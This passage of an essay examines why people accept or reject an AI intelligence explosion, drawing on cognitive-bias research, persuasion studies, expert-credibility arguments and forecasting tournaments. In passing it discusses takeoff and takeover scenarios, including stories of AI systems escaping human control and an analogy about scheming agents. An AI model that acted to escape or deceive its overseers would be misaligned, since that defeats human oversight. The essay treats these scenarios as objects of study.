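But if the proponents are right, even people with good intuition about exponential growth will underestimate progress. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 4.4 years. Someone who expected every doubling to take 12 months would predict a 21-fold improvement over that period, and someone who expected the same absolute gain every year would predict about a fivefold improvement.

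Opinion polls also provide some evidence against Kurzweil's explanation. The public expects advanced AI sooner than researchers do. If poor intuition about growth were the main reason for disbelief, we would expect the opposite, because the public has less mathematical training. The polls covered when AI would arrive, not how fast it would improve afterwards, so they don't rule out the explanation, but they make it hard to believe that exponential growth bias accounts for most of the split.

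### Expecting growth to last too long

Real exponential growth always meets a limit, and it is hard to tell from the early stages where that limit is. Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but slows down smoothly as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it reaches 31, compared with 32 under pure doubling. After ten years it reaches about 500 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen about 970 instead of 32,768. An exponential curve fitted to the first five years would match them closely but overestimate year fifteen by a factor of about 34.

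Psychologists have studied overestimates of growth much less than underestimates. The best evidence comes from *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022), which reports two rounds of the same forecasting task. In late March 2020, the average forecast for 5 April was 270,000 cases, and the true number was 341,000. In the second round, which used figures up to 7 April, the average forecast for 16 April was 752,000, but growth had slowed more than the forecasts allowed for, and the true number was 678,000.

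About half the participants in the second round still guessed too low, so some very high guesses must have pulled the average up. Fansher and colleagues suggest that weeks of news about exponential growth may have led people to expect it, or that people reacted to differences in the shape of the data. The first explanation might also apply to a community that talks constantly about exponential progress in AI, but this is only an analogy.

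The scale of a graph can also affect how people estimate exponential growth. On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve bends sharply upwards. On a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it becomes a straight line that is easy to extend. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their estimates were much more accurate with logarithmic graphs. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people underestimated growth on ordinary graphs and overestimated it on logarithmic ones. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic scales, so people who study them may get used to extending the line without expecting it to bend. This is a guess that has yet to be tested with AI charts.

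*Machines of Loving Grace* points out that Kurzweil's own chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. A list that includes more events the closer it gets to the present will produce a similar line. People who draw up such lists know much more about recent centuries than about remote ones, so the line could partly reflect that gap in their knowledge.

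Experts can misjudge growth too. Before Germany's first lockdown, experts and politicians repeatedly warned that infections would rise exponentially, and one mathematician told the public that people don't understand this kind of growth. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* argues that a straight line fitted the daily number of new illnesses far better than an exponential curve did. The forecast may have failed partly because people believed the warnings and changed their behavior, which helped slow the virus.

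### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

People who judge growth accurately can still be misled by a good story. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, which reports experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the most famous experiment, participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then chose whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

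Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on forecasters is closer to the question of AI. In July 1982, they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could come about. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more likely.

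Some critics think participants in the Linda problem understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. That can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each of them saw only one version. But how often people commit the fallacy does depend on how the question is worded. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey problem, 65 per cent committed it when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent when asked how many people out of 100.

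None of these problems involved AI, but accounts of takeoff often have the same form as the story about Poland, in which each event gives a reason for the next. *AI 2027*, which narrates an intelligence explosion month by month, is one example. If such a story contains ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. A reader who multiplied the probabilities, as Nielsen did, would notice this, but one who asked only whether each step made sense might come away thinking the story likely.

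When a detailed story makes people think an explosion is more likely, some of that increase may be justified. Someone who thought an explosion was impossible because they couldn't see how one would start learns something from a story that describes a workable route. They can reasonably raise their estimate for an explosion in general, as long as they don't consider this particular version more likely than the general claim. The increase is unjustified when it comes from details that make the story vivid without making the event more probable, such as the name of an imaginary company or the month in which its managers lose control.

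Sceptics are at a disadvantage here because "progress slows down" is a broad category rather than a single story. It covers many possibilities, such as a shortage of chips, diminishing returns, a war or a change in the law. Tversky and Derek Koehler found in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge a broad category to be less likely than the total of its parts when they estimate each part separately. When they asked about causes of death, the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole. If the same holds for AI, readers may underrate the chance of a slowdown unless somebody lists the ways it could happen.

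### What imagining and explaining do to a forecast

Explaining or imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Lee Ross and colleagues had participants read a real patient's case history and explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll found a similar effect from imagination alone. Before the 1976 presidential election, he had some people imagine Gerald Ford winning and others imagine Jimmy Carter winning, and each group became more inclined to expect the result it had imagined.

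The same process could affect people who write about takeoff for a living, because they repeatedly explain how an explosion would unfold, as well as critics who have spent years explaining why AI will disappoint. These experiments measured expectations just after a short exercise, so we can't tell from them whether years of practice strengthen the effect or whether it weakens as people get used to the exercise.

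How easily people can picture an event also affects how likely they think it is. In an experiment reported in the 1985 paper *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented illness. Imagining that they had caught it made students think they were more likely to get it when its symptoms were ordinary, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

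If this applies to AI, people should find the early part of a takeoff easier to believe than the later part, because it is easier to imagine. They can easily picture software writing more software, since it already does, but a mind far beyond any human one is very hard to picture, and Vinge thought our models would fail there. This would fit the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which few people expected a quick jump to superhuman AI, though that result has many other possible explanations.

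Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reduced the bias in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) by having people explain a second plausible outcome as well as the first. A reader of a takeoff scenario could try the same thing by writing an equally detailed account in which automated research stalls.

### Whether the idea just sounds absurd

Proponents often say, as Nielsen did, that people reject an intelligence explosion because it sounds like science fiction. Yudkowsky developed this hypothesis in two essays from 2007. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he argues that people judge strange things to be improbable. This shortcut usually works, but it works poorly for the distant future, which has often turned out stranger than people in the past would have accepted.

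His other essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, is about people who treat films like *The Terminator* as if they were past events to learn from. Screenwriters choose a film's events to make a good story, so the film is not evidence of what machines will do. Treating it as evidence can lead people to dismiss an intelligence explosion because it reminds them of a film, or to accept it because they have seen it happen in one.

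It is hard to find direct tests of whether the name given to the intelligence explosion argument affects belief in it. A good test would randomly assign people to read the same argument under different names, such as "the Singularity" and "a feedback loop in automated research", and see whether the first name lowered their estimates of its likelihood. AI Impacts described the argument to researchers in plain language, without mentioning robots or the Singularity, and fewer than a quarter called it quite unlikely. No comparison group read a version that sounded more like science fiction, so we can't tell how much the plain wording helped.

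AI Impacts' repeated surveys provide a different, weak test of whether strangeness is the main obstacle to accepting the argument. Between 2016 and 2023, conversational AI went from science fiction to an everyday product. If strangeness had been the main obstacle, researchers should have become more willing to accept the argument, but their median rating didn't change. But talking to a chatbot may not make superintelligence feel less strange. Field's interviews suggest another obstacle, fear of ridicule, which would keep academics quiet even if they didn't find the idea absurd.

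Studies of science fiction have mostly measured whether people approve of a technology, not whether they expect it. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people familiar with science fiction approved more of copying a mind into a computer. Familiarity may have made uploading seem less strange, or people who like such ideas may choose to read about them. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read science fiction or something else, then asking them about an intelligence explosion.

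### Thinking style and numeracy

Psychologists use puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong to measure how readily people check their first intuition. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people who did well on such puzzles were less likely to hold religious or paranormal beliefs (*Analytic cognitive style predicts religious and paranormal belief*, 2012).

The implication for belief in an intelligence explosion is unclear. Careful thinkers should reject the idea more often if believing it resembles believing in ghosts, as critics who call it a religion suggest, but accept it more often if disbelief comes from a lazy intuition about growth. Either pattern would be better evidence about the believers than about r, because careful thinkers can all be misled by the same bad evidence.

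The closest results on AI concern people's knowledge of it and their willingness to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Being open to using AI is very different from expecting it to improve itself, but the result counts against the idea that ignorance always makes people dismiss AI. A study of numeracy would need to test people's skill instead of asking them to rate it, since tested and self-rated knowledge of AI gave opposite results in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

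The table lists the biases and the direction in which each would push someone judging an intelligence explosion.

| Bias | Direction | Tested on beliefs about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating exponential growth | Towards rejection, if AI progress is exponential or faster | No direct test known; dates given in polls fit it poorly |
| Extending exponential growth past its limit | Towards acceptance | No direct test known |
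| Conjunction fallacy | Towards acceptance of detailed takeoff stories | No direct test known |
| Imagining or explaining an outcome | Towards whichever outcome a person has pictured or explained | No direct test known |
| Difficulty of imagining an outcome | Towards rejection, especially of superintelligence | No direct test known |
| Treating strangeness as improbability | Towards rejection | Only indirectly, through surveys of researchers |
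| Treating fiction as evidence | Either way | Partly, on support for autonomous weapons |

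## Studies of persuasion and of the speaker's credentials

Psychologists ran most of those experiments on other topics, but a few researchers and campaigners have given people arguments about advanced AI and recorded whether they changed their minds. Nearly all of these studies measure fear of a catastrophe, so they provide only indirect evidence about belief in an intelligence explosion.

### An evening at Harvard

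On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent about 35 in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both times.

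The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted "40–60%" as 50 and "60–80%" as 70, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one range. A person whose estimate went from 59 to 61 per cent would also be counted as rising 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

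How people reacted depended a good deal on how much they said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

There were only ten experts, so the 20 per cent who moved down were two people. Even if experts in general moved up as often as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none of these ten did. The experts evidently reacted differently from the newcomers, but perhaps no differently from others who had heard a great deal.

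All the groups started with estimates at about the same level, and by the end of the evening the newcomers were more worried than the experts. If the experts and well-read people had already heard the arguments and adjusted their estimates, they should have started higher than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a talk like this wears off, or people who keep reading eventually find good replies. Or perhaps the only newcomers who attend a lecture with such a title are already anxious. The measure of familiarity is also flawed, because Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event. Someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might decide that they had known only a little before.

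The study had no control group, so it can't show how many answers would have changed after an hour's talk on another subject. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, which would exaggerate the rise if unconvinced people were more likely to leave. The audience was also unusual in that 93 per cent agreed, before the talk, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence.

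The question was about catastrophe, not takeoff, so a person could leave the hall more frightened because they now expected AI systems to gain power over decades, without an intelligence explosion.

### Votes at two debates

Two audiences heard both sides argued by people who believed them, and both moved slightly towards the sceptics.

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their argument about takeoff in person, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Because the motion assumed that an explosion would happen, the vote measured belief in a takeover by one project. Before the debate, 45 people were for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards 32 were for it and 33 against, and many more were undecided than before, as Hanson said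 they should be.

Hanson technically won, but the result depended on two or three people. If both sides had lost the same proportion of supporters, the final count would have been about 34 to 31 in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson thought the win probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually win such votes. In an earlier debate, against the economist Bryan Caplan, he started 42 to 10 behind and finished 25 to 20 behind, which also counted as a win.

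At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing to the opponents, so they won. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and the people who replied may have differed from those who had been in the hall.

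Chance alone could produce a swing like this. If one person in ten changed sides for reasons unrelated to the debate, the two-thirds majority would lose about 6.7 points and gain about 3.3 from the minority, a net fall of just over 3 points. This is one reason contrarians tend to win. Neither vote is good evidence that sceptics have better arguments. Still, neither audience reacted as the Harvard audience did, perhaps because the sceptics at these debates had equal time and wanted to win.

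### Written arguments

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in what it describes as small and scrappy polls. Every participant read one of eleven arguments, introduced as a reason to think that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and estimated the chance of such a disaster before and after reading it. The comparison group read an irrelevant argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

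In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest gave the same answer twice. The average rise was about 1.3 points. People found the argument about music more compelling than most of the others, though it did badly at raising their estimates. Many may have rated how sensible the paragraph sounded without thinking much about whether it supported the conclusion.

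Thirty-five per cent of AI Impacts' participants changed their answers after a short text, and 39 per cent of the Harvard audience did after an hour. The changes among AI Impacts' participants nearly cancelled out, but at Harvard 29 people moved up and only six moved down. If all six downward moves were noise, and noise pushed another six people up, then about 23 of the 89 people in the audience moved up because of something that happened that evening, which could include a wish to please the speaker.

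Counterarguments made a large difference. In AI Impacts' first round, which printed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In later rounds, which left out the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Because this comparison is between separate rounds, the participants may have differed in other ways. Still, if a few lines of reply can reverse an argument's effect, people's reaction to the case for an explosion depends heavily on whether they read it in a book, where the writers choose the objections, or hear it in a debate.

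Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar experiment with specialists. He randomly assigned each of them one of four texts and asked for their views on AI before and after reading it. One text came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicts that automated AI research will soon lead to superintelligence. Another, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and readers of the four texts reacted similarly.

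Field reads this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews that resist argument. That may be true, but only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. An excerpt that takes under five minutes to read is also a weak test of whether an expert can change their mind. Among the respondents who said what had put them off, one complained that such writers "extrapolate naively" from a set of data points, and another compared the method to Kurzweil's. Both are objections to the claim that human-level AI is near, and someone could hold them while accepting that human-level AI would set off an explosion.

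The largest experiments are by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Many critics had feared that the first concern would displace the second. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of American and Dutch audiences, which also found that news items and videos raised awareness of extinction risk. Women and people with a bachelor's degree were more receptive than others.

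Other tests were run by people who want the public to worry more, and they are weaker evidence. In Noah Wilson's pilot, 52 per cent of readers said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned. His summary mentions no control group, and people are poor judges of how much a text has changed them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, arouse more concern than extinction. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious had focus groups record their reactions as they listened. It recommends starting with present problems, then discussing the attack on Hugging Face, and leaving catastrophe until last.

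That may be good advice for a campaigner, but a message can win supporters without persuading anyone that AI will improve itself. None of these experiments measured how likely people thought an intelligence explosion was before and after they read the case for one.

### What researchers like and where reviewers stop

Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, also wrote *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) with Collin Burns. For this study, 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductory readings and talks on AI safety. They rated *More Is Different for AI* highest. It was written by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, and points out that AI systems have repeatedly developed new kinds of behaviour as they grew larger. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last. According to Field's summary,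 the researchers preferred technical pieces written for, and usually by, machine-learning researchers.

This doesn't tell us whether the researchers were responding to the author or to the argument. A machine-learning researcher has the right job title, but also writes in a style and chooses evidence that other researchers find familiar. To separate these effects, Gates and Burns would have had to give the same text to two groups under different names. They also measured how much researchers liked and agreed with each piece, which is not the same as how much it changed their minds.

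Ajeya Cotra's essay on why AI may be hard to control came second to last. In it, a child who has inherited an enormous company must choose an adult to run it and can't tell the honest candidates from the schemers. Wilson based his article for the public on the same analogy, and about half of his readers said they were more concerned afterwards. An analogy can help people who are new to a problem but irritate those who work on it every day and can see where the analogy fails.

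Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* show more exactly where informed readers disagree with an argument. Clara Collier complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case depends on AI jumping suddenly to superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly argue for the jump. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied that the case doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because an AI system that overtook people gradually could still escape their control. If Harms is right, a reader can accept the claim in the book's title and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

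Scott Alexander found much of the book's basic case persuasive. He was least happy with its story of an AI takeover, in which a new technique suddenly makes one system far more capable, and he thought it read like needlessly dramatic science fiction. The philosopher William MacAskill was unconvinced by the book's comparison between AI training and human evolution.

All four had followed the subject for years, so their reactions don't show what fails to persuade an ordinary reader. But Collier and Alexander, who disagree about the book as a whole, both had trouble with the speed of the change. The Harvard survey included no questions about that speed.

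### When a speaker's standing persuades

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in the 1980s that people can be persuaded in two ways. When people care about a question and are able to think it through, they weigh the arguments. Otherwise they rely on cues that take less effort, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Petty and Cacioppo called this the elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments.

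In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal that everyone should pass a comprehensive examination before graduating. Some students heard that their university might introduce it the following year, others that it might do so in ten years. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, attributed either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Students who might have to take the examination responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to the source.

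Most people are like the second group when they hear about an intelligence explosion. It seems remote, and even someone who cares about it can't easily check an estimate of r. The theory therefore predicts that they will judge the claim by who is speaking, and that an engineer at an AI company, who has both the motive and the knowledge, will pay more attention to the argument.

A speaker's characteristics have a limited effect on persuasion. Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell's 1993 meta-analysis found that differences in the speaker's expertise accounted for an average of about 16 per cent of the variation in persuasion, more than any other feature of the speaker. That average is probably too high because it came from studies that had found a significant effect. Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research concluded that credible speakers are usually more persuasive,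 with exceptions such as when the audience already agrees.

The effect of a speaker's credentials may also fade. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read articles on several subjects, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students were told that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, more students changed their minds when the article was credited to Oppenheimer. After four weeks the difference had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the claim better than its source.

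In AI Impacts' experiment, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. A reader of the results pointed out a likely reason. According to the argument, experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants had started with an average estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11. Many of them therefore learned that the experts were less worried than they were, and deferring to the experts would have meant lowering their estimates.

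### What signatures add

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no reasons, so readers can judge it only by who signed. Hundreds of people did, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The many professors on the list made the worry harder to dismiss as a fringe belief. Because executives also signed, critics could argue that companies were advertising the power of their products or hoping for rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

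The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed this too, as did Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Bannon and Prince Harry are not experts on neural networks, but their signatures helped show that people who agree on little else supported the statement, which made it hard to dismiss as the cause of one party.

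In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a letter asking governments to prepare tools for slowing AI development. They could plausibly claim to have seen what outsiders hadn't, and they were asking for something that might cost them money. Psychologists have found that arguing against one's own interest can make a speaker more persuasive. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but could be as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stronger ones.

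A list of signatories shows that a view has reputable supporters but not how common it is. The companies employ many thousands of people, and an engineer who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never seen the letter. Only surveys that record disagreement as well as agreement can measure the balance of opinion.

The signatories of these texts also did not declare that an intelligence explosion was likely. The 2023 sentence is about extinction from any kind of AI, and people can want the precautions in the other two without expecting an explosion. It isn't known how much the signatories' names increase agreement even with the texts themselves. A pollster could find out by showing the signatures to only half the respondents.

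### Three researchers and one prize

An appeal to the most distinguished researchers fails when they disagree. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an advertisement for the Toronto event, introduced Bengio as one of the world's leading experts and mentioned that he had won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. LeCun was due to argue against him in the debate. All three had won for the same work on the neural networks behind today's AI, so the prize gives a listener no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

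Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Field notes that LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. They disagree less about the earlier steps of the argument. LeCun accepts that machines will one day be more intelligent than people, but he doubts that language models will get there because he thinks they lack an adequate model of the physical world. He expects engineers to build later systems so that they stay under control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. None of the three is known mainly for work on whether research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up.

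Knowing only that two experts expect an explosion and one doesn't is not much help. In the earlier example, learning that a researcher expected an explosion doubled the odds that r was above 1. Learning that a researcher didn't would reduce the odds by about a fifth, because 70 such researchers in 100 would say no if r were above 1 and 85 if it were below. If all three experts had reached their views independently, someone who began with an even chance should raise it to about 77 per cent. If the first two had been convinced by the same evidence, or by each other, their agreement would be little more evidence than one expert's view, and the chance would be about 62 per cent. Hinton and Bengio have been friends and colleagues for decades, and both changed their minds at about the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their views are probably far from independent.

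Their changes of mind may still count as evidence. Bengio had thought superintelligence was a long way off, and it is uncomfortable to announce that one's life's work may be dangerous. LeCun can answer that recent systems impressed people by their fluency, which he considers a poor sign of understanding.

Looking for the expert with no stake in the answer cannot settle the disagreement between Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and he later founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he stands to gain if language models stop progressing. Bengio runs a non-profit that develops safer AI and is easier to fund if people are worried. Each may have arranged his career to fit his beliefs, rather than the reverse.

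In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky cited the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion and knows that it is known. He and Hanson both knew the theorem and had still argued for years, which Yudkowsky called "really quite embarrassing". Experts who disagree in public for this long must have started from different assumptions, or at least one of them isn't giving the other's opinion the weight it deserves.

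### Which experts to trust

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how someone who can't judge a technical question might choose between rival experts. He suggested looking at how well each side answers the other, how many other experts agree, what qualifications each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Qualifications are of limited use here because the question calls for expertise in machine learning, economics and forecasting, and few people have all three. A distinguished computer scientist who gives a figure for the whole chain of reasoning is working partly outside their expertise, and so is an economist who assumes that research will be automated.

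Experience improves people's judgment only if they find out when they were wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people can trust an expert's intuition if the subject is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. A researcher who has trained hundreds of models has good intuitions about the next one, but nobody has experienced an intelligence explosion. It is therefore reasonable to defer to that researcher on why a training run failed, but much less reasonable to do so on what would happen once AI systems did the research without people.

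Field argues that skill in machine learning isn't expertise on risk either, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. But deferring to specialists in AI safety is also a problem, because people who don't believe in a danger seldom devote their careers to it. A 2009 survey of philosophers found that about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15 per cent of philosophers in general. Few atheists would feel obliged to adopt the specialists' view, even though the specialists knew the arguments best.

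Field found a similar division on a question closely related to the intelligence explosion. He asked whether existing machine learning methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with technical machine learning ideas. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so these results may reflect one social circle more than the profession.

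The credibility of staff at the leading AI companies is the hardest to judge, because they have both inside knowledge and a financial interest, and outsiders don't know how much that interest biases them. But outsiders can separate insiders' reports from their predictions. An auditor with access to the company's records could check a report such as "AI wrote most of our code last month". A prediction such as "AI will run the laboratory by 2028" depends on judgement, which makes it much harder to tell inside knowledge from wishful thinking.

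Laypeople can also ask whether a speaker stands to gain or lose by making a claim. An employee who says that the next model will be astonishing is saying what investors hope to hear. One who says that progress has stalled, or that the company should stop, has more to lose, and so deserves somewhat more credence. This test isn't reliable either, since a warning that a product may be too powerful can also make it look impressive. Goldman thought that a record of past success might often be the best evidence a layperson has, because even someone who can't follow the argument can see whether the predicted event took place.

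## Forecasting tournaments and the record of past forecasts

Goldman's advice to look at past successes is hard to follow for an intelligence explosion, because one has never happened and forecasts of it can't be scored yet. Forecasting tournaments are the nearest substitute. They can help show why informed people disagree about advanced AI and which of them did better on shorter-term questions.

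### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 forecasters took part, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's reasoning.

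Most of the long-range questions ran to 2100, so the institute couldn't wait to reward accuracy. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and who correctly predicted what other participants would say. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring everyone to the same good forecast. These were the median estimates for 2100:

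| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists, who thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others.

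The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mentions that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain this pattern, so some of the disagreement may come from a general sense of how fragile the world is.

Some of it may also come from how people express small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for percentages and others for odds such as 1 in 1,000. Those who gave odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody measured it.

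The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that experts who spend months arguing about the end of the world are probably unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the gap between experts in general and superforecasters may be smaller than the one measured in the tournament.

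### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. To test this, the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

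Eleven participants, including nine superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The study calls them skeptics, but "doubters" is a safer name because they doubted a catastrophe, not necessarily an intelligence explosion. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

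Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The doubters' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

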